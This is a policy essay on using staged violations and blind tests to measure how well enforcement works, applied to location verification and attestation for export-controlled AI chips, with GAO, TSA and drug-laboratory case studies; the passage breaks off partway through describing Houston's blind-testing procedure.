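# Planted Violations and Covert Tests of Enforcement, with Application to Governed AI Chips

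## What planted violations test, and how AI chips are policed

A planted violation is a breach of the rules that an overseer stages or arranges to see whether enforcement catches it. The overseer knows from the start where the breach happens and what signal should follow. Airport security agencies use this method when they send testers through a checkpoint with mock weapons. It suits any field in which enforcers know only about the cheating they detect, as is now the case with the policing of AI chips. Companies use these chips to train and run AI models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China and some other countries, but smugglers have continued to supply those countries. In early December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law requiring advanced chips sold abroad to have some means of verifying their location.

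### The missing denominator

Suppose an agency catches nine violators in a year. Whether that is good news depends on how many violators there were. The number caught, C, equals the number of real violations, N, multiplied by the share that enforcement detects, d:

C = N × d

The agency knows C. It knows neither N nor d, and very different pairs of the two give the same C.

| Real violations (N) | Share detected (d) | Caught (C) | Missed |
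|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0% | 0 | 50 |

The agency's records contain only the "caught" column, so ten cheats under good enforcement look the same as ninety under bad enforcement. A year without alarms is equally consistent with perfect compliance and a broken detector.

Planted violations let the agency estimate d, because it knows how many it staged. If it stages 20 and enforcement catches 2, the estimate is 10%, so nine real catches would suggest about 90 real violations. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the staged cases resemble real ones, and 20 cases leave a wide margin of error. If enforcement catches none of the 20, the agency can't estimate the number of real violations this way, because it would have to divide by zero. That result shows that a clean record is very weak evidence of compliance, but it doesn't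 show that anyone cheated.

Known cases of chip smuggling don't show how much goes undetected. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compares smuggling to an iceberg of which investigators see only the part above water. He says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% is hidden. If 50% is hidden, the total is twice the known volume, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times the known volume. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models from these cases. One estimate that Tavenner cites is that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers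 of early 2026.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combines Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It finds that chips from the American designer NVIDIA were probably reaching China through university purchases, transshipment in Southeast Asia and a $4.6 billion importer already under US scrutiny. Work like this shows that smuggling happens and roughly how, but it can't measure the share that goes unnoticed, because it starts from traces that somebody noticed.

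The gap also makes chip diversion easier to deny. On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts his remark with press reports of open sales in Shenzhen and of $1 billion worth of chips reaching China in three months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

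### What counts as a planted violation

The detection rate of an enforcement system is the share of planted violations it catches. A violation it fails to catch is a miss, and an alert set off by lawful conduct is a false alarm. A high detection rate is easy to get if the overseer ignores false alarms, since a system that flagged every chip in the world would catch every planted violation. So the overseer has to count false alarms too, which takes a record of how the system treats lawful operators, and planted violations don't provide one.

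A covert test uses planted violations without telling the people who are supposed to catch them. It is blind when the people or laboratory under test do not know that a case is a test, and double-blind when those who hand over the case do not know either. Suppose an analyst at a regulator receives an alert about a chip in the wrong country. The test is blind if the analyst does not know that someone staged the move, and double-blind if the company that forwarded the alert does not know either, so its manner or wording cannot tip the analyst off.

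Several familiar practices resemble planted violations but measure something else. An announced inspection examines a real operator, who has had time to hide any violations. Surprise inspections reduce this problem. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the pending chip bill for requiring only "periodic" inspections, which would let a cheat move the evidence before the auditors arrive. But even a surprise inspection looks for real violations, and an inspector who finds none can't tell whether there were none or the inspection missed them.

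A honeypot is a decoy that an investigator leaves out for real offenders to attack. It tests offenders, whereas a planted violation tests the people who are supposed to catch them. American chip enforcement already has one secret practice aimed at offenders. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden location trackers in real shipments that they considered at high risk of diversion. Because the shipments were chosen for their risk, the trackers can't show what share of the whole trade is diverted. Tracking a random sample would have provided an estimate of that share, and so another way to estimate the denominator.

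In an open proficiency test, a laboratory receives samples whose correct answer the organiser knows, and the laboratory knows it is being tested. The result measures what its staff can do when they try, which may be much better than their routine work. In a search for device flaws, by contrast, engineers attack a chip's safeguards and list the weaknesses they find. The list is useful to the chip's designer, but a chip with no known weaknesses can still send alerts that nobody reads.

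### Attestation, location checks and metering

A governed chip is an AI chip subject to a rule that requires its operator to report or limit the chip's location, software or use. The operator is the company or state body that runs the chip. A regulator can learn about the chip from a distance through three kinds of technical evidence.

Attestation is a cryptographically signed report by a chip of its identity and the software it runs. It goes in four steps.

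1. During manufacture the maker places a secret key inside the chip. It keeps a certificate for the matching public key, with which anyone can check the chip's signatures but nobody can forge them.
2. A verifier, such as the regulator or a company working for it, sends the chip a challenge: a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, puts this into a report together with its identity and the random number, and signs the report with its secret key.
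4. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, checks that the number is the one it just sent, and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved values.

Without the fresh number, a chip's old, honest report would pass for a new one. A report that passes all the checks shows that a particular chip was running approved software at that moment. It does not include the chip's location or the customer's name. A failed or missing report is harder to interpret. A chip's report will fail the comparison if the operator installed a lawful update before the regulator listed it, and a chip that sends nothing may be in the wrong hands, broken, or switched off.

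Location verification means checking where a chip is, whether by inspection, by company declaration or by the time a signal takes to reach known computers. The signal method, often called ping-based or delay-based, rests on the fact that no signal outruns light. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. If the round trip takes time t and signals travel at speed v, the chip can be no further away than

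distance ≤ v × t / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark server by cable. The strict limit, at the speed of light in a vacuum, is 1,500 kilometres. Each landmark's limit defines a circle around it, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. The chip signs its reply with its key, as in attestation, because otherwise any computer near the landmark could answer for it, so the location check is only as trustworthy as the key.

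Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that if a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, a quick enough reply to a nearby server rules out that it is further away. A slow reply proves much less. Congested networks and roundabout cable routes add delay, so a chip sitting lawfully in its rack can look distant and cause a false alarm. CSET puts the method's precision at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Light in fibre covers 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so an extra delay that small can make a chip look 20 miles further away.

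CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judged ways to locate a chip on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, video inspections, mailed-in hardware and inventory software all fell short on security, and some fell short on other criteria too.

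Metering records how much computing a chip has done, or what kind. A meter in the chip or in its controlling software keeps running totals, for instance of hours in use, arithmetic operations, or data exchanged with other chips. The pattern of use over time gives some idea of the kind of computing, because training a large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging data in step for weeks, while answering users' questions produces a load that rises and falls with demand. The chip can sign its totals and number its reports, so that a missing report leaves a visible gap. The regulator compares the totals with what the operator declared.

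### From a signal to a penalty

None of these techniques stops anyone by itself. A failed check has to trigger an alert, and an analyst has to read it and decide that it is more than a network fault. Inspectors then have to reach the site, in a foreign country and with that country's consent, before the chips are moved. Finally, prosecutors or licensing officials have to impose a penalty. Some violations are lost at each step, and the losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that location checks flag 90% of displaced chips, analysts pursue half of the flags, and inspectors arrive in time in 40% of the cases they take on. The whole process then catches 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%, of displaced chips, even though a technical trial of the location check alone would show a 90% detection rate.

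Planted violations are attractive here because they can go through every step of enforcement except the penalty, and the overseer can see where each one stopped.

In the United States the chain ends at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS now gets its leads from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies that report themselves, and checks on overseas buyers. Signals from the chips would be a new source. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

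An operator or chip seller may not want to report its own customers. CSET therefore recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and for reporting when it is elsewhere. It also recommends having a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

### Enforcement in December 2026

The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 alongside a matching House bill. It would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), this could mean inspections of the buyer's site, company declarations, or location pings. (The article calls the declarations "attestations", but they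 are statements by a firm, not a chip's signed reports.) What the law would achieve depends greatly on which of these Commerce accepts, because a smuggler could satisfy a rule that required only declarations by lying.

Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise but quotes the bill at length, gives the deadlines in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The basic requirement would take effect within a year of enactment, compared with 180 days in the 2025 draft. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so these might not arrive until about the end of 2030. Commerce would also have to issue a reporting rule within the first year. The rule would require a report to BIS, after a reasonable time for repairs, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it may lawfully be. Evidence of tampering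 would also have to be reported.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the bill, along with two other China-focused export measures, to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and he gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal. The measures were still not law on 7 December, when Scott said he was confident that they could pass that month (EconoTimes, *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China*). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed only the House's own texts of the defence bill and no compromise version, so the clauses from March may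 still change.

The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA seems to have taken a different view in private. According to Newsroom America's retelling of an MIT Technology Review interview, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing and NVIDIA did not answer requests for comment, so this is one interested lawmaker's account.

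NVIDIA's later conduct fits it, though. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it covers more than 100,000 chips. It estimates location from server telemetry and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. After that announcement, it is hard to argue that location verification is infeasible. A better objection is that it is untested, which staged diversions could address.

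Some parts of the technology are readier than others. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study, judged delay-based checks feasible and fairly cheap. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. CSET is more cautious. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and thinks the shortcomings have had too little attention. Attestation works on only some chips. Developers have demonstrated signed location checks on NVIDIA's 2022 H100 chip, but Voltgrid News reports that the attestation Fleet Intelligence uses is available only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It is probably the case that the H100 has the hardware and the product doesn't support it. Either way, the tool doesn't cover a large stock of older chips, and NVIDIA has given no date by which the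 neoclouds must comply.

Metering is further off. Fleet Intelligence lets customers monitor how their chips perform, so some of the raw data exists, but NVIDIA offers the tool to regulators as a check on identity and location, not as a record of how much computing the chips have done. Demand for such a record may grow. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that, under a Commerce rule in effect since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres need a US licence to supply firms headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If these are the points that US export rules have used since 2023, the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Location pings would not reveal that an owner was renting out chips over that limit, because the chips could stay in their approved building all year. Foster also plans a stricter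 bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and the system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

None of these measures, as their sources describe them, includes covert testing. The clauses Rehman quotes oblige Commerce to require a mechanism, study better ones and collect reports of failure, but do not oblige anyone to stage a failure and see what happens. The remote-access rule sets a licensing threshold, and the site visits NVIDIA promises to continue are checks on real customers.

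CSET's proposal comes closest. It would let companies develop, test and evaluate methods of their own choosing for a period, after which BIS could mandate the ones it finds most suitable. The existing comparison of methods is a simulation by Feldgoise and his colleagues. Across more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Real detections could fall well short of the simulated ones if alerts go unread. The bill's reporting rule would at least give a tester a definite delay to measure. If the regulator moved a test chip, meaning a governed chip it controls or has borrowed, to a prohibited location, the failed check ought to be reported to BIS, and the regulator could count the days until it was.

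## Choosing which violation to stage

A regulator could move a test chip to a prohibited country, rent chips to a barred customer, let a chip stop communicating, or try to buy chips in the name of a company that doesn't exist. The choice depends on what the regulator wants to learn. A few tries by a clever tester are enough to find out whether a breach can succeed at all, but measuring how often enforcement catches breaches requires a random sample. People often mistake evidence that a breach is possible for evidence of how often breaches succeed, and more tries by the same clever tester don't measure that rate.

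### Whether a breach can succeed

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has staged many breaches to see whether they would succeed. Three of these tested controls on radioactive material that could be used in a "dirty bomb", which scatters the material with ordinary explosives. Buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the states that issue licences in its place.

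For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper. One applied to the NRC for a licence to buy radioactive material. The examiner phoned to ask for corrections and then approved the application, and the licence arrived about four weeks after the company applied. The investigators altered it to remove the limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to ship them machines containing the material. The other company applied to a state, whose examiners said they would visit the company's office before granting a licence. It had no office, so GAO withdrew the application.

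Nine years later, GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) described a test using three fictitious companies, for which investigators rented vacant space. They made no attempt to make the space look like a working business. Site visits stopped two of the licence applications. On the third, the official accepted the company's assurances without examining key parts of the business, and GAO got its licence. It then secured commitments from sellers for enough material to reach the next, more dangerous category. For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators bypassed the regulator and sent a forged licence to two vendors. Both shipped the material, and GAO refused the deliveries so that it was returned safely.

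These results (one success in two, one in three, two in two) should not be read as a trend, because the operations tested different things. The 2007 operation tested the examiners and the sellers, the 2016 one mainly tested site visits, and the 2022 one tested only the sellers. But each success was enough on its own to disprove the claim that the controls would stop a bogus buyer. After the 2007 test, the NRC suspended its licensing programme until it could decide what to correct.

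GAO has also tested export controls, including those that BIS enforces. Kutz (2009), in *Military And Dual-Use Technology*, reports 12 cases in which a front company sought sensitive goods such as night-vision equipment and missile-guidance components. It bought ten of the items, borrowed one, and confirmed by price quote that it could have bought the other. The purchases exposed a gap in American law, which let sellers supply the goods to domestic buyers without checking who they were, so they were not planted violations. The planted violation came when investigators mailed dummy versions to a country known as a transshipment point, with the cooperation of that country's government. The boxes passed through US customs unopened. Kutz does not report the number of shipments, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate. Enforcement officials were not surprised, since they could not search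 every package.

A regulator planning such a test on AI chips should therefore establish beforehand which rule the planted violation would break and who has a duty to notice it. Otherwise, it may record a failure by people who had no such duty.

*Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Bagdoyan, 2025), the most recent GAO example, describes a test of subsidised health insurance. GAO used fictitious identities to apply through the federal insurance marketplace, sometimes directly and sometimes through brokers, and acted as ordinary consumers would. All four applicants for late 2024 got coverage. The marketplace told one applicant that it had verified their income from documents, but GAO had sent none. For 2025 GAO used 20 identities, including the same four. The marketplace approved 19, and GAO dropped the other application after a broker stopped responding. The marketplace later cancelled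 one applicant's coverage for lack of citizenship papers. The remaining 18 still had coverage in September 2025, costing the government over $10,000 a month.

### Why a string of successes is not a rate

Eighteen of GAO's 20 fraudulent applications succeeded, but GAO warns against reading this as a 90% success rate for fraud. It describes the results as illustrative and says they "cannot be generalized" to everyone enrolled. This is partly because there were few applicants, and partly because GAO designed the applications itself instead of drawing them at random from the fraud that people really attempt. Submitting 2,000 applications of the same design would show very precisely how the marketplace treats that design, but not what share of real fraud gets through.

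The arithmetic is simple. Suppose cheats can take several routes. If a share w₁ of them take a route on which enforcement catches d₁ of attempts, and so on, the overall detection rate is

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Suppose 90% of cheats take a well-guarded route where enforcement catches 95% of them, and 10% take a neglected route where it catches 5%. Overall, enforcement catches 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%, of cheats. A clever tester who finds the neglected route and tries it five times has a 77% chance of never being caught, and so of measuring a catch rate of 0% instead of 86%. An unimaginative tester who tries the guarded route five times has the same chance of being caught every time and measuring 100%.

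Repeated attempts can also make enforcement look worse than it is. If enforcement catches 90% of attempts, a tester who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting through at least once, and one who makes 20 has an 88% chance. A report that GAO testers got through is therefore compatible with quite good enforcement, and readers can't judge enforcement from it without knowing how many times the testers tried and how they chose their targets.

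To estimate a detection rate, the tester has to select targets at random. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes how the Inspection office of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) does this at American airports. The office writes one scenario, picks airports at random from the relevant size categories, and has its testers carry out the scenario in the same way everywhere. In fiscal year 2016 it ran a single scenario, an assembled explosive device in carry-on luggage, 280 times at larger airports. Random selection lets the office apply the result to airports its testers never visited, but not to a different device or a different route through the checkpoint. Each detection rate applies only to its scenario, and combining the rates into an overall rate requires the weights w, which depend on what cheats choose to do.

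Random sampling can miss rare routes. If cheats use a route in one attempt out of 100, a random draw of 20 attempts has an 82% chance of not including it. The omission matters because cheats can switch to a route once they learn that it works. In the example above, if word of the neglected route spreads until 90% of cheats use it, the overall detection rate falls from 86% to 14% without any change in enforcement. A clever tester's discovery of such a route is therefore a warning that the detection rate could fall, even though it is a poor measure of the current rate.

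For radioactive material, a regulator may only need to know whether a violation can succeed, because a single successful buyer could do enormous damage. One smuggled AI chip is nearly harmless, and the worry is about hundreds of thousands of them, so a chip regulator mostly needs to know how often violations succeed. It still makes sense to begin with a few hand-picked tests. If enforcement misses even the most obvious violations, the regulator can start fixing it before paying for a large sample.

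### Picking scenarios from a risk assessment

At the time of the 2019 audit, a second TSA office, Security Operations, ran its own covert tests of how well screeners followed procedures. Its officials told GAO that they chose scenarios mainly by using professional judgment about which procedures screeners tended to get wrong. They did not consult the agency's formal risk assessments or classified intelligence.

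The TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 attacks through the expedited lanes, where passengers the agency considers low-risk keep their shoes on and their laptops packed. Of the 30 covert test scenarios that Security Operations planned for fiscal year 2017, only one used an expedited lane. The public version of GAO's audit omits details of the risk assessment, so readers can't tell what share of the listed attacks involved those lanes. But one scenario is little coverage for 20 attacks, and GAO found that the mock weapons and explosives used at checkpoints did not reflect the assessment either.

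In its defence, Security Operations said that its tests were meant to cover the full range of screening procedures and that its officials watched the results for procedures with low detection rates. But past results come only from routes that somebody has already tested. An untested route has no recorded failures, so relying on past results never raises its priority.

Department of Homeland Security policy treats risk as a combination of threat (how likely an adversary is to try something), vulnerability (how likely the attempt is to succeed) and consequence (how much harm would follow). When Inspection picked scenarios, it gave most weight to threat, drawing on current intelligence as well as the risk assessment. It used consequence as a minimum requirement, staging only attacks that would kill people if real. It mostly set vulnerability aside, because the tests are meant to find vulnerabilities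 and there is little point in testing for one that everybody already knows about. GAO accepted this approach but criticised Inspection for not writing it down, since later managers would have no baseline to judge or change.

A chip regulator could do much the same, measuring consequence by the number of chips at stake. The figures below are invented.

| Breach | Attempts a year | Chips per attempt | Chips at stake | Share | Tests, out of 40 |
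|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller ships chips to a prohibited country | 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 40% | 16 |
| Approved data centre rents chips to a barred customer | 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 20 |
| Owner moves chips to an undeclared site in the same country | 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 7.5% | 3 |
| Small buyer resells chips, which then stop reporting | 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.5% | 1 |

The resale of a few chips would rank first by number of attempts but ranks last by chips at stake. The regulator would learn almost nothing from a single test of it, so it might run at least five tests of every breach and correct for the extra tests when it combines the results. Suppose enforcement catches 50%, 10%, 80% and 80% of the four breaches, in the order of the table. The simple average is 55%, but the average weighted by chips at stake is 33%, because enforcement does worst on the breach with the most chips at stake.

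The weak point of any such table is the column of attempts, which the regulator has to guess. It will probably start from known cases, as GAO did in 2009, when it chose goods partly from published enforcement cases. Kutz notes that seven of the items had featured in indictments and convictions. Known cases are a reasonable guide to what smugglers want, but they tilt the tests towards methods that investigators already know how to spot. It would be a mistake to base every test on them, and a regulator could reserve perhaps a fifth of its tests for plausible breaches that have never led to a case.

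### How strong a cheat to imagine

How easy a breach is to catch can depend on who commits it. Homeland Security estimates threat from an adversary's intent and capability. For chips, it helps to separate three levels of capability by the trace each would leave.

- A naive cheat breaks the rule and hides nothing. A chip in the wrong country keeps answering location checks, and the checks fail.
- A skilled cheat has a cover story. The regulator sees a chip that has stopped reporting, along with paperwork that gives an innocent reason.
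- A state-backed cheat has money, time and the help of officials. The only trace may be a small disagreement between records that different organisations hold, such as a customs office and a data centre's landlord.

GAO's testers mostly posed as unsophisticated cheats. In 2007 they used only public information to prepare their applications, and in 2016 they left their offices bare. Their successes are more worrying as a result, because an official who approves a company with an empty office would presumably also license one with desks and a receptionist. But the two site visits that stopped GAO in 2016 don't show that the same officials would have stopped a better-prepared applicant.

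If stronger cheats are harder to catch, the detection rate against naive cheats is an upper limit on the rate against stronger ones. A regulator should start with naive scenarios, which are also the cheapest to stage, and move to more sophisticated ones once enforcement catches most of the naive ones. Reports of detection rates should state how sophisticated the planted violations were, since even a 95% rate means little without that information.

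The assumption behind the ceiling is usually right, but it can fail because large schemes involve more people, money and documents, any of which can give them away. The $4.6 billion importer that Kondi traced was already under US scrutiny, while a person with eight chips in a suitcase might attract none. So a few tests at the higher levels are worth running early, before the naive ones go well.

### How quickly the list goes out of date

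The levels also shift, because AI now gives ordinary cheats skills that used to be rare. The clearest evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests whether advanced AI models can break into simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

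AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike the April range it had no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

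The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Breaking into a company network also differs from deceiving a governed chip, but enforcement depends on ordinary networks too, including the servers that send location checks and the databases that record where each chip should be. If a regulator had decided in April that only a state could break into a well-secured network, it would have had to reconsider by December.

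Cheats may soon be able to avoid a model's safeguards by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its maker's supervision. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, open-weight models will match the cyber skills of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, by about the middle of 2027. The gap may not hold, since AISI cautioned that its finding does not predict whether open-weight models will replicate the big jumps of spring 2026.

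AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded even that trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, task length grows by a factor of 2^(12/4.7), or nearly six, in a year. A scenario list that the regulator revises once a year would match the cheats at first but fall far behind them before the next revision.

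Reviews at least twice a year seem more sensible, with an extra one after any result as surprising as December's. Security Operations already gave its airport teams new scenarios every six months. By contrast, Bagdoyan found that the agency running the insurance marketplace had not updated its fraud risk assessment since 2018, although the programme and its controls had changed.

Age alone is a bad reason to drop a scenario, though. A doctored licence fooled sellers in 2007, and a forged one fooled sellers again in 2022. GAO reports that, as of March 2026, the NRC had still not required sellers to check with the regulator that licences for this category of material are valid. The list continually needs new hard scenarios, but an easy one should stay until enforcement reliably catches it.

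### A scenario template

Both TSA offices write scenarios that state the test's purpose, the item involved and how the tester will carry it out. Inspection also decides beforehand what data its testers will collect and what would justify throwing out a result. GAO explains that setting these exclusion rules early prevents anyone from discarding results later to get the answer they want.

The template below adds what a chip regulator would need. Its example is a naive breach in which a test chip licensed only for Malaysia turns up in Japan. The deadlines are illustrative. The control team is the few people who know about the test, supervise it and can stop it.

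| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Title and dates | Name, version, date of next review | Displaced chip, version 1, January 2027; review by July 2027 |
| Question | Possibility or rate | Rate: how often does enforcement catch chips that leave their licensed country? |
| Rule broken | The exact duty, and who bears it | The chip must stay in Malaysia; the licence holder is responsible |
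| Reason for choice | Likelihood, consequence and source | Shipment by resellers: 40% of chips at stake in the risk assessment |
| Strength of cheat | Naive, skilled or state-backed | Naive: no cover story, and the chip stays switched on |
| People and equipment | Who acts, with which test chip | Two of the regulator's staff; one chip registered to a Malaysian data centre |
| Action | What they do, where and when | They take the chip to the regulator's building near Tokyo and connect it on a randomly drawn date |
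| Expected signal | The trace an honest, working system would record | A landmark server in Tokyo receives a signed reply within 2 milliseconds, so the chip is within 300 kilometres |
| Who should notice | Each step, with a deadline | Verifier raises an alert in 1 day; licence holder reports to BIS in 30; BIS opens a case in 60 |
| Catch or miss | The dividing line, fixed beforehand | Catch: BIS opens a case by day 60. Otherwise a miss, recorded with the step where it stopped |
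| Data to record | Times, decisions and reasons | Time of each alert, who read it, what they decided and why |
| Exclusions | What would void the result | The chip breaks in transit, the landmark server fails, or someone on watch learns of the test |
| Stopping the test | Who can end it, and on what grounds | Any member of the control team, if the chip goes missing or an innocent firm faces a penalty |

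## Making a planted case pass for a real one

A well-designed scenario still fails if the people being tested recognise it as a test, because they then take more care than usual. Someone may tip them off, as has happened at airports, or they may notice that a form is too neat or that a chip has no recorded history. In the earlier illustration, enforcement caught 18% of displaced chips, partly because analysts pursued only half of the flags. Analysts who recognise the test cases will presumably pursue all of them. The measured rate then doubles to 36%, although enforcement still catches only 18% of the chips that are really smuggled.

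Open tests also skip much of the route that real cases take. Most crime laboratories test their analysts with samples from a vendor, which arrive in the vendor's packaging with the vendor's forms. These samples can show that an analyst knows how to identify cocaine, but they never pass through the police property room, so they can't reveal that it mixes up labels or that requests get lost on the way. Similarly, a chip regulator that hands an analyst a practice file doesn't learn whether a real alert would have reached the analyst.

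### Known and disguised samples

Much of the evidence that people perform differently when they know they are being tested comes from medical and drug-testing laboratories in the 1980s. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) regularly mailed test samples to laboratories and also sent some disguised as patients' specimens through the normal channels. Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982) concluded in *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* that good results on the mailed tests did not necessarily imply good work on routine specimens. Most of the laboratories had perfect scores on the mailed tests but scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the disguised ones. Some had given the mailed samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them repeatedly, or sent them to another laboratory.

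In *Crisis in Drug Testing*, Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985) reported on 13 laboratories that served methadone clinics. The clinics submitted prepared urine samples as if they came from patients. The share of drug-containing samples that a laboratory reported as negative ranged from 0% to 100% for cocaine, 11% to 94% for barbiturates and 5% to 100% for morphine. False positives were generally rarer, though one laboratory reported methadone in 66% of the samples that contained none. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that open tests usually showed accuracy of 90% to 95%, but only about half of the country's drug-screening laboratories were enrolled in the main testing programmes, and those may have been the better ones.

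A fairer comparison uses the same laboratories and similar samples, some sent openly as tests and some sent blind, disguised as real samples. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, did this with 50 commercial laboratories that had volunteered. The laboratories apparently missed more drugs in the blind samples, but the researchers had significant trouble carrying out the blind tests and comparing them with the open ones. So it is fairly well established that laboratories do worse on blind samples, but not how much worse. Part of the gap may not reflect how carefully the laboratories worked, since a blind sample can also get lost or spoil before it reaches them. This doesn't make blind tests less useful to an overseer, because the same thing happens to real samples.

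The US Department of Transportation took up the idea. From the start of its drug-testing programme in 1988, it made employers send laboratories blind specimens, which were urine samples of known content submitted under a fictitious donor's name. It reduced the number over the years and dropped the requirement from 1 January 2018. In its final rule of November 2017, the department noted that blind specimens had revealed no false positives in more than 25 years, and that laboratories still faced regular inspections and quarterly proficiency tests.

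That record is a good reason to trust positive results, which matters because an innocent driver can lose a job over a false positive. But it is not evidence about misses, which were the bigger problem in 1985. Federal agencies test their own staff under separate guidelines, which require blind samples equal to at least 3% of the specimens an agency expects to collect in a year, according to J. J. Keller's *Subpart J Blind Samples Submitted by an Agency*.

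### How Houston makes a mock case

The Houston Forensic Science Center, an independent body that took over the city police's crime laboratory in 2014, has published unusually full details of how it disguises tests. It began doing this in September 2015 with blood samples from suspected drunk drivers. When the programme was announced, the center's quality director, Lori Wilson, acknowledged that staff were already required to treat open tests like routine work, but said "when you're being tested you're likely to be hypersensitive" (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015). *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure.

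1. The quality division, which does no casework and reports directly to top management, invents a case. It takes a name from a fake-name website, picks a Houston address from an online map, and obtains a genuine police case number that fits the date of the supposed offence.
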